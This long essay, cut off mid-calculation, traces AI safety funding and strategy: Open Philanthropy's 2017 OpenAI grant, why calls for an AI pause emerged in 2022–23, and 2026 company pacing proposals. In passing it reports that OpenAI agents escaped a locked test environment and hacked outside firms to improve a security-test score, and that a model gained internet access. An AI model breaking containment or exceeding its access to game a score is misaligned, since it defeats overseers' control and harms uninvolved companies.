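In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, or $10 million a year for three years. Each year's payment nearly matched what AI Impacts expected the whole field to spend on AI safety in 2017, yet most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, so $10 million would have covered roughly a third of its costs that year.

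OpenAI asked Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. Under it, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. He and one other board member were to oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance, and he planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

Open Philanthropy said in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for the grant depended more on the partnership than on what OpenAI would do with the money. It argued that if AI that could transform the world arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than organisations working only on reducing risk. It considered DeepMind the only other organisation that clearly fitted this description. Open Philanthropy argued that close involvement would let it encourage safety research inside OpenAI,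 make such research more respectable elsewhere, and prepare for situations that nobody could predict ten years ahead.

This reasoning assumes that OpenAI or a similar company will keep advancing AI. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it expected further progress in AI research to benefit society overall, despite the risks, and it thought general support for OpenAI was likely to be beneficial even apart from the partnership. It did not compare the grant with spending $30 million on slowing AI down.

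Open Philanthropy disclosed that its technical advisors Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Daniela later became president of Anthropic. Christiano has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, where he sits on the safety and security committee.

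Disclosure let outsiders judge the conflict, but it doesn't show whether the ties affected the decision. Karnofsky's friends could have told him things about OpenAI that other funders didn't know, but they were also the people most likely to make working with OpenAI seem natural.

### Was it a mistake?

Criticism began within weeks. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else in return for the seat, most likely Open Philanthropy's public backing as a safety-minded funder.

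Someone familiar with the decision later defended it anonymously in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*. They thought there was effectively no chance that OpenAI's founding had depended on the grant, and that without it OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round somewhat earlier or received more from its other backers. On the board, Karnofsky had encouraged the other leaders to spend time thinking about safety and governance, though the defender admitted it was hard to show what difference this made.

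One critic answered that the grant could have mattered even if OpenAI already existed. The critic compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive AI system. If OpenAI can already afford *N* draws, another $30 million raises its chance of at least one success by

0.99ᴺ × (1 − 0.99³⁰).

That is 26 percentage points if OpenAI has no other money, about 10 if it has $100 million and about 1 if it has $300 million. So the answer depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. A former board member of Vicarious, another AI company, rejected the comparison because investors also pay for a good story and smaller successes along the way.

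Karnofsky has conceded part of the criticism. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that faster progress leaves less time to prepare and is bad, all else equal. But he thought OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents. He said he was less keen than most people on picking a favourite developer and helping it race ahead, and preferred what he called the "caution frame", in which everyone works together to avoid building something they can't control.

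By 2021 he had left the board. Participants in *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI* noticed that Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined it, and guessed that she was his replacement. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Critics on LessWrong now cite this as proof that the seat gave little control. One defender replies that the dismissal might well have lasted, and another participant thinks the real mistake was giving up the seats held by safety-minded people.

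Given later events, the grant looks like a worse way to govern OpenAI than it did in 2017. It is harder to say whether the grant shortened the time available for alignment research, because nobody knows how much OpenAI would have raised without it. For the question of a pause, Open Philanthropy's stated reasons are more informative than the outcome, because they show that the field's richest funder looked for the most effective thing it could do and chose to join a leading developer.

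### Shares and jobs

Several donors had a financial interest in AI companies. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk all invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014. Tallinn led Anthropic's first $124 million investment round in May 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Bankman-Fried led the next round, of $580 million, in April 2022.

An investor in an AI company could lose a lot from a pause, though people also invest to gain a say over safety. Tallinn's later priorities, which include speed limits for AI, certification of data centres, committees with a veto, and off-switches, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, are hard to explain by self-interest. Karnofsky's support in principle for a pause also went against his family's financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

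Far more people had a stake through their careers. 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy funded heavily, recommended safety jobs at the leading companies and listed vacancies on its job board. The companies also paid better. AI Impacts estimated in 2017 that a researcher who moved from a poorly funded charity to OpenAI might cost about ten times as much to employ. Several leading researchers had already moved from MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute to OpenAI or DeepMind.

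Some people working on AI safety also helped advance AI itself. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj points out that Christiano and Dario Amodei helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. They meant it as an alignment technique, but it also turned language models into useful products. Amodei then pushed OpenAI to train much larger models. henryaj admits that all this might have happened without them.

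Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind "Plan A", refused to sign. This is direct evidence of financial pressure on what people could say, but the promise covered only criticism of OpenAI by its former employees, who could presumably still have argued for a treaty in general terms.

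Company jobs are also a limited explanation for the strategy because there were few of them. AI Impacts estimated that at the end of 2016 DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers and OpenAI had about one. In 2023 the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic may have had between 20 and 80 people altogether. No such jobs existed in 2010, so they cannot account for the views people in the field held then.

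### Did funders buy agreement?

Funders can shape a field by choosing people who already agree with them. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us", although it also saw their different starting assumptions as a reason to talk to them. Musk's gift went mostly to technical research by design. In 2016 total spending on AI safety doubled, while budgets for strategy grew by only about 20%. AI Impacts suggested a practical reason, that funders find it easier to see how to train technical researchers and give them work.

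None of this shows that a funder turned down work on a pause. There is no known refused application from before 2022, and no known written policy against such grants. This is weak evidence that funders would have tolerated such work, because there were no pause groups to apply.

Applicants might also have censored themselves by proposing only what they guessed funders wanted. The conditions for this existed by 2017. In a footnote to its explanation of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy warned that an organisation that gets most of its money from one source may become dependent on that funder and "accountable primarily to us". It added that OpenAI had plenty of other income, but that this was less true of its other AI safety grantees.

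However, there is no testimony that this happened. AI Impacts noted that few organisations worked on public outreach and that all of them were "stepping carefully", but it attributed this to a fear of framing the subject badly, which is closer to the worries about respectability than to those about funding. An old draft grant proposal showing that the applicant cut a section on slowing AI before submitting it would be much better evidence.

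Two organisations with independent money provide some evidence that funding was not the main obstacle to a pause campaign. In 2021 MIRI received almost $20 million from Buterin and the anonymous donor, more than Open Philanthropy has given it in total. The Future of Life Institute received far more, with no conditions attached. If fear of Open Philanthropy had been all that held them back, either could have started a campaign that year, but neither did so before 2022. This evidence is not decisive, because they may have needed time to change course after depending on other donors.

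The simplest explanation for Open Philanthropy's choices is that its leaders did not favour a pause. Karnofsky said in 2023 that he would pause AI if he could, but that he hadn't held this view a few years earlier. He had changed his mind because he thought researchers could already learn a great deal from existing systems, while slightly larger ones might be dangerous. In the podcast interview, he said that if he learned extremely powerful AI was three months away, he would try to show that it was dangerous and use the result to argue for "a broad slowing of AI research", though he wasn't very optimistic. With decades to go, he preferred to pay for people early in their careers to become experts.

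After 2017, money probably helped preserve the strategy mainly because one funder provided about four fifths of the grants. This gave its staff's sincere opinions unusual weight. Even if no one acted in bad faith, a strategy that did not appeal to them had few other sources of funding. If there had been ten equally large funders, one or two might have paid for work on a pause out of curiosity or disagreement.

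### Money for a pause since 2023

The campaign groups that want a pause are still poor, though other organisations that support one are not. These figures give an idea of the scale:

| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, total budget | under $0.6 million | 2023 to mid-2026 |
| MIRI, donations | $16.3 million | December 2025 to early 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, AI safety grants | about $35 million | 2025 |
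| Future of Life Institute, all spending | $46.2 million | 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety grants | about $400 million | 2025 |

Coefficient Giving expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* shows that it gave $22.7 million to a single research group in October. That is more than 37 times what PauseAI had spent in total over about three years. PauseAI wanted $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million a year to grow as planned. In mid-2026, it expected to run out of money in October.

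PauseAI US, a separate organisation, began with gifts of roughly $400 to $10,000 that let its founder, Holly Elmore, leave another job, according to *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. It also received a grant from Lightspeed Grants, a fund supported mainly by Tallinn. After several smaller grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it nothing in its main 2024 round, and PauseAI US had enough money only until the end of that year. Elmore has since named that fund and the Future of Life Institute among the organisation's supporters.

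Elmore also says Open Philanthropy gave her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win. This is the most direct testimony that a major funder avoided pause work to help a company. But it comes from a disappointed applicant, and Open Philanthropy's account is not public.

MIRI's recent history doesn't fit that accusation well. It now argues for an international halt. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years and raised $3.4 million of a $6 million target, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million. Moskovitz is Coefficient Giving's main source of money and an early investor in Anthropic. He gave the money personally, so the gift may be little evidence of what his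 foundation's staff would approve, but he was evidently willing to support an organisation that wants to stop the AI companies.

The Future of Life Institute has separated itself furthest from the industry. It accepts no money from large technology companies or from anyone trying to build AGI, according to its *Finances*. Buterin's gift still covers most of its costs, but he has no say in its decisions. The institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, nearly ten times PauseAI's entire budget since 2023, and gave $26.7 million to other organisations.

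Funders who support a pause in principle have reasons not to pay for a campaign. Karnofsky feared that campaigners would get a partial pause instead of a global one. Work might then move to other countries, or a temporary ban on large training runs might create an overhang and then a fiercer race. He preferred responsible scaling policies because people who disagreed about the danger could still agree on them. Others object to PauseAI's demands, such as requiring official approval to train any model with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a size that a hobbyist can manage.

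Campaigning is also riskier to fund than research, because a failed campaign can turn a subject into a party-political dispute, while a failed research project usually just wastes money. By one estimate, organisations working on AI governance employ about three times as many people in research as in advocacy. American law also bars private foundations from earmarking grants for lobbying. This rule applied throughout the years before 2022 and would have made a campaign for a treaty harder to fund than a paper about one.

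## Why did the consensus break in 2022 and 2023?

MIRI's leaders had lost faith in their main research programme by the end of 2020, and Yudkowsky's despair about alignment became public in November 2021. Yet he did not call for a worldwide halt until March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This delay helps to test four explanations for the field's earlier unity: values, social pressure, money, and beliefs about the technology. Each implies a different answer to who should have changed position first, and when.

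### From "Death with Dignity" to a call for a shutdown

Dai dates the end of the unity to "Death with Dignity", which Yudkowsky posted on 1 April 2022. The post does not recommend a pause. Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should help it die with "slightly more dignity". A critic's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, sums up his practical advice as maximising the log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance that humanity survives, the log odds are

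log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

which rise by one whenever the odds double. Going from a 1% chance to 2% counts for about as much as going from 50% to 67%, so someone who thinks the situation nearly hopeless still has a reason to work on long shots.

Yudkowsky did not apply this measure to a treaty, although a treaty with little chance of success could score well on it. He took a race between AI projects for granted. He imagined researchers at DeepMind finding signs that a new AI might be planning to deceive them, and managers carrying on anyway, partly because other projects were close behind.

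The date and some jokes in the text left readers unsure how seriously to take it. A MIRI colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the pessimism was sincere and not very new. In 2014 the *Financial Times* had reported that Soares saw only a 5% chance of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful for a while after the Puerto Rico conference. So at least one of MIRI's leaders had been close to despair eight years earlier without asking for a pause.

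A few days after Yudkowsky's post, lc argued on LessWrong that people this pessimistic should try to get leading AI researchers to stop. One commenter replied that a researcher who is told "screw you for hastening the apocalypse" will ignore better arguments later, and that safety advocates should treat such researchers as future allies. This was more than seven months before ChatGPT's release, so public excitement about chatbots cannot have prompted the exchange.

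In June 2022 Yudkowsky published MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He wrote that none of the difficulties was impossible to overcome "if we had 100 years to solve it using unlimited retries". On this view, humanity mainly lacks time, which is a reason to pause. But he still thought, as he had in 2021, that a halt could not last, because GPUs were everywhere and algorithms kept improving.

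ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Grace's essay on slowing AI followed in December, though it dealt with objections she had been hearing for years. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. They wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and a government moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. The institute had not asked anyone to slow down when it gathered thousands of signatures in 2015.

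Yudkowsky did not sign, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* on 29 March he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted countries to shut down the big computing clusters, track every GPU sold, and cap computing power, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He added that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Nine months earlier he had listed the spread of GPUs and the progress of algorithms as reasons why a halt could not work, but he was now proposing ways to control both.

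The next day, an interviewer asked Yudkowsky why he had written the article, since governments were unlikely to adopt such a treaty. Yudkowsky said he had thought so too, and had assumed the idea had no popular support. But friends kept telling him that people outside the technology industry were open to it, and he said that perhaps he had been wrong. He added that it would lack dignity not even to try to say what ought to be done.

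Some people in the field had reservations about the new demands. The interviewer worried that a moratorium on systems that were not yet dangerous would look like crying wolf. One LessWrong reader thought that nobody could prevent people from training models like GPT-4 on individual processors, and that developers who feared a ban might hurry. Another planned to sign the letter but would have preferred a conditional promise to shut down AI programmes once enough other countries and companies had agreed to do the same.

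On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The three lab heads were willing to acknowledge that risk publicly, but none had signed the March letter calling for a pause. Also in May, a Dutch software entrepreneur, Joep Meindertsma, founded PauseAI.

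### Which explanation fits the dates?

If beliefs about the technology had kept a pause off the agenda, people should have changed position when those beliefs changed, and given technical reasons. Yudkowsky's change of position partly fits this explanation. He no longer expected alignment research to succeed, which gave him more reason to want a halt. But he had reached that view by 2021, and in June 2022 he was still arguing that a halt could not work. GPUs were no scarcer when he called for a halt in March 2023, but by his own account his opinion of the public had changed.

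MIRI later described its change of course in the same way. In a newsletter of April 2024, its first since July 2022, MIRI (2024) announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, but more hopeful, "relatively speaking", that governments might agree to hold back the most advanced AI for a very long time. Either change alone might have left the old strategy in place, because MIRI would have had little reason to seek a pause if it had still been hopeful about alignment or had seen no chance of governments agreeing.

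For other people, technical beliefs mattered more. Karnofsky came to favour a pause in principle because he thought researchers could already learn a great deal from existing systems. The LessWrong reader who had long advised waiting changed position partly because AGI had begun to seem ten years closer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave people evidence about both AI and public opinion, so it is hard to tell which persuaded those who began supporting a pause in early 2023. Yudkowsky's reasons are easier to identify because he explained them within a day.

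If values explained the consensus against a pause, it should not have broken suddenly, since a chatbot does not change anyone's mind about death, progress or future generations. People at MIRI seem to have kept their values when they changed strategy. They wanted a halt long enough for the world to find "some realistic path forward", not a permanent end to advanced technology. If they could oppose a pause in 2021 and demand one in 2023 while holding the same hopes, those hopes had never ruled out a temporary halt.

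If social pressure had kept people from supporting a pause, we would expect many to come forward once somebody respectable did. The open letter did attract signatures quickly, including from scientists with reputations to lose. One LessWrong commentator thinks the main change at MIRI after 2022 was that it became much more willing to criticise AI companies and effective altruists openly. But Yudkowsky had spent twenty years saying things that made him look strange, so it is hard to believe that embarrassment kept him from calling for a pause.

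A milder version of the explanation, which doesn't assume a taboo or cowardice, fits him better. He had mostly discussed AI with people in or near the technology industry, and assumed everyone shared their attitudes. As long as nobody campaigned for a pause, nobody found out how the public would respond, so the belief that a campaign was hopeless went untested.

Financial independence made it easier to ask for a pause, but something else must have made people want one. Those with the least to lose financially did move first. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute had their own money, and PauseAI's founder came from outside the field, while the heads of the AI companies held back. But MIRI and the institute had had their large gifts since 2021, two years before they campaigned for a pause. Musk's behaviour also fits a financial explanation poorly, because he signed the letter and started an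 AI company, xAI, in the same year.

### From an open letter to a draft treaty

Six months was an arbitrary length for a pause, and the letter left open who would check on compliance. Later proposals replaced the fixed period with a condition. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, that any superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, and that countries should jointly forbid it. In October the Future of Life Institute organised a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

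MIRI's Technical Governance Team then published its draft agreement in November 2025, which included the details that earlier researchers had left to others. The parties would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-4, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of chip common in AI data centres, would have to be in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

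A rough calculation shows how the two limits fit together. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might manage 40% of that during training. Sixteen of them would therefore reach the banned level after

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. A hobbyist with fewer chips than the limit would need even longer, which answers much of Yudkowsky's old worry about people building AGI at home. It doesn't answer all of it. A method that needed a hundred times less computing power would cut the five years to less than three weeks. For this reason the draft also restricts research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to verify. That part would be hard to enforce, since inspectors cannot easily tell what a few mathematicians are working on. The drafters themselves conceded that governments did not yet have the political will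 for such an agreement.

### The companies' conditions

In mid-May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party in AI. On 4 June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI had argued for a different approach in a report on 3 June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted.

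Marina Favaro and Jack Clark set out Anthropic's position in *When AI builds itself*. Their main concern was "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was already writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, though people still chose the goals. Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development so that alignment research and society could keep up.

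Favaro and Clark expected Anthropic to slow down or pause once systems for checking compliance existed, as long as its closest competitors did the same "in a verifiable manner". Several well-funded companies in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Favaro and Clark thought verification would be harder than for nuclear weapons, because training runs are easier to hide than missile silos and whoever continues in secret may take the lead. One company could pause immediately, but that would achieve much less because it would mainly change which company was ahead.

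This is close to the conditional promise the LessWrong reader had wanted in 2023, although "we expect that we would" is weaker than a promise. It was also the most specific description of a pause that any leading AI company had offered. Anthropic committed to researching the missing verification systems and to holding discussions with governments and other companies.

In July Demis Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body that would examine advanced models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. In *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) compared the proposed body to FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate one another. The same month, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a security test.

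Also in July, employees of the leading companies, eventually 1,386 of them, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. One signatory warned that this approach would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected, "It is their company. They could just stop," as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

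On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argued that companies should slow the growth of their models' abilities now. His first reason was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer. His second was that the agents in OpenAI's incident had behaved like a devoted swarm, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

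Amodei's plan had three parts. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

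Within nine hours, Musk, Sam Altman and Hassabis had all publicly agreed with Amodei (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), though Hassabis added that the details needed work. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. This severely limits the plan. He hoped to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, but if the American lead is shorter than that, companies cannot gain that time without an agreement with China, which is the hardest part of the plan.

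OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026. It also paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of them gained limited access to the internet. These pauses were not coordinated, since OpenAI decided by itself when to stop and resume, and no competitor had to do the same.

The first joint agreement after the September statements did not include a slowdown either. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a deliberately light arrangement in which companies police themselves, with outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

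Critics had a financial explanation for Anthropic's change of position. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was worth almost $1 trillion in June and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for the sale only days before it called for a pause. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that keeps every company in its place hurts the leader least, and a company that looks responsible may face milder laws.

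But Altman and Musk agreed too, even though their companies were behind. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. If the companies that were behind were acting out of self-interest, they should have objected, unless all of them were more afraid of Congress. That is quite possible, since legislators were pressing for action and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that if the companies meant what they said, they could slow down without waiting for the government, and if they did not, people would know it was a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. This test is a little unfair to someone who believes that only a joint slowdown helps, but it partly applies because Amodei had asked for some things that a company can do alone.

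### Why many people still oppose a pause

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI would bring great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

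This is hard to reconcile with what Favaro and Clark had written in June, that having the option of a temporary pause would be good for the world and that Anthropic expected to join a verified one. Perhaps Amodei meant only a long or unilateral pause. He rejected the build-first strategy almost by name, writing that his "Race to the Top" is not about hurrying to finish a safe AI before somebody else finishes an unsafe one. Instead, a company is supposed to set an example that its competitors will want to copy. Yet his first reason for not pausing is that the wrong countries might finish first, which is the same argument Yudkowsky made about careless projects in 2006.

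Amodei also defended his earlier silence. He thought a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. In his view, studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Karnofsky had thought the opposite that year. Their disagreement was about the technology and could arise without either of them hiding anything. But in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had given another reason, a political one, why safety advocates used to ask only for modest measures, which "felt like all that was possible". Yudkowsky had made a similar political judgement before March 2023.

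Other opponents doubt that any agreement would hold. One expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. Sacks and others in Silicon Valley say a slowdown would let China catch up.

Nobody has reliably measured how AI safety researchers' opinions are now divided. Respondents to the Effective Altruism Forum poll were self-selected, and many do not work on AI. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want the means to slow down, but at least one of them, Amodei, does not want a pause.

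## Would earlier preparation for a pause have helped?

Dai thinks early AI safety researchers clearly erred by not stressing that nobody might be able to solve alignment in time without a long pause, perhaps of several decades. Dai expects their defenders to reply that nobody could know how hard alignment was without trying to solve it. But *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* argues that MIRI's plan was bad even given what people knew in 2013, because a small team working quickly and in secret could not have checked its own design.

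Dai compares this to cryptography. When researchers publish a proof that an encryption method is secure, everyone in the field has good reason to look for flaws, yet it sometimes takes years to discover that the proof relied on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. A superintelligence would be harder to check than a cipher, and MIRI would have had far fewer reviewers. One participant replied that experts can build systems that are probably quite secure, and that using a thoroughly checked AI might be right even without the world's permission. Dai would want thousands of researchers to examine the design for years or decades, which is the kind of time a pause is meant to provide.

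Dai also argues that it gets harder to admit the need for a pause as a movement grows. Its members' income, status and identity come to depend on promising to solve the problem, so they are reluctant to say that the work needs decades. Dai sees the same danger in recent efforts to get effective altruists working on AI welfare, concentration of power and AI-powered persuasion, problems that may also be impossible to solve without a long pause. MIRI doesn't fit this argument well, though, because its leaders had invested more than almost anyone in solving alignment and were among the first to give up and call for a halt.

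### What people did and did not prepare

Dai listed the preparations the field could have made before there was a race. The table shows the closest thing to each that happened before 2022.

| What Dai wanted | What people did |
|---|---|
| Admit that alignment research might fail | In 2014 Soares gave sufficient safeguards a 5% chance. At the end of 2020 MIRI's leaders said they had lost faith in their main programme. |
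| Say that failure might make a pause necessary | Bostrom argued in 2014 that delay would probably make superintelligence safer, but did not ask for one. |
| Make no plans to build a world-changing AI without wide agreement | In 2013 MIRI rewrote its mission so that it would build one only if necessary, but it went on to plan for a pivotal act. |
| Study politics, social movements and large-scale coordination | Shulman wrote about arms control in 2009 and Dafoe about international politics in 2018. Hardly anyone studied social movements. |
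| Discuss the obstacles to a pause | Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed many of them in 2013. |
| Persuade leading AI researchers and get them to warn the public | The Future of Life Institute brought many of them together in 2015. |
| Gather money, people and institutions for a pause | Nobody did. |
| Seek an early ban, start an international project while banning others, or be ready to oppose a race | Bostrom discussed an international project in 2014. |

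By 2018 the field had done a fair amount of the thinking about a pause, but it had not taken the steps that only supporters of a pause would take, such as building an organisation to campaign for one.

Earlier outreach might not have achieved much. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI. He said he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. New AI systems changed his mind, so better arguments in 2010 might not have persuaded him. One critic of MIRI guesses that more work on governance could have produced public statements about superintelligence a year or two earlier. The critic notes that these statements began only when Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, got involved.

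### Was there anything to pause?

Countries have agreed to pre-emptive bans before, although the reader who told Dai that there was little to pause in the early years called such a ban incoherent. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and in 1995 countries banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. Negotiators of those treaties could describe what they were banning, but in 2005 nobody knew which programs or computers would lead to AGI, so a treaty would have had to be very vague or very broad.

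Part of the distinction needed for a pause existed early on. Most people who want a pause today would stop work on AI agents that approach general intelligence but allow narrow tools. Karnofsky argued in 2012 that AI built as a tool would be safer than AI built as an agent, though he was considering how to build AI safely, not what to prohibit.

The objection also depends on when the race began. OpenAI's founders already saw themselves as competing with Google in 2015, although *Timeline of AI safety* dates the "arms race" to ChatGPT's release in late 2022. So from 2015 there was something to slow down, and the field still had seven years to prepare before ChatGPT.

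### Did warnings start the race?

In his 2013 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik worried that talking too openly about an arms race might accelerate it. If he was right, some of the preparation Dai wanted could have done harm. Dai had advised the Singularity Institute in 2004 to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI".

The evidence on DeepMind is mixed. According to an article Dai cites, Legg got the idea of AGI from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel. But Yudkowsky still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible in 2000, so the talk was not a warning. Legg did take the danger seriously. He told a LessWrong interviewer in 2011, a year after DeepMind began, that AI was his number one risk for the century.

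One participant in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* thinks MIRI may well have brought AGI closer by telling people about AI, but that its plan to build an AI itself hardly mattered to other developers. The participant doubts that Hassabis founded DeepMind to beat MIRI, since Hassabis probably expected MIRI to build nothing powerful.

OpenAI is the clearest case. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In May he emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2023 he said on Twitter that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He may have been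 teasing a critic, but the 2015 email was private and is consistent with the tweet.

Altman's email warns about AI and also expresses a belief that nobody could stop it. The warning alone is not a reason to found an AI company. He also needed the belief that AI couldn't be stopped, which most of the AI safety field shared. If the field had given the same warnings but treated a pause as a serious possibility, he would have had a weaker argument for building. He might still have started OpenAI, since ambitious people can easily find reasons to do what they already want to do. *What just happened?* calls this pattern "jumping down the slippery slope", in which people think an outcome is so inevitable that they see little harm in contributing to it, and so bring it about sooner.

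Anthropic's founders already worked in AI, so warnings about AI did not draw them into the field. In 2023 the company said it was founded because AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and its founders were not confident that this would go well. This worry explains why they wanted their own company with more emphasis on safety.

A commenter on *What just happened?* thinks that drawing attention to AGI will inevitably make some people race towards it, either because they don't believe in the danger or because they hope to win and use their influence for safety. The commenter isn't sure that the field made a mistake, because every other way of raising the alarm might have had the same effect. Another LessWrong user thinks the warnings improved matters, since AGI might otherwise have come from a financial firm or a company with no interest in safety.

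The founders' reasoning that a careful developer should try to build superintelligence first is easier to examine. In her 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace describes a model in which a careful developer divides its effort between safety and speed while a rival puts all its effort into speed. The careful developer's chance of winning falls from 50% if it puts no effort into safety to zero if it puts all its effort there. The rival can use half of the careful developer's safety work. Grace found that with plausible numbers the careful developer should still put all its effort into safety and let the rival win.

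A simplified version shows why. Let *s* be the share of effort that the careful developer spends on safety, and suppose that its chance of winning is (1 − *s*)/2. If it wins, its AI has a safety level of *s*. If the rival wins, the level is *s*/2. The average safety level is then

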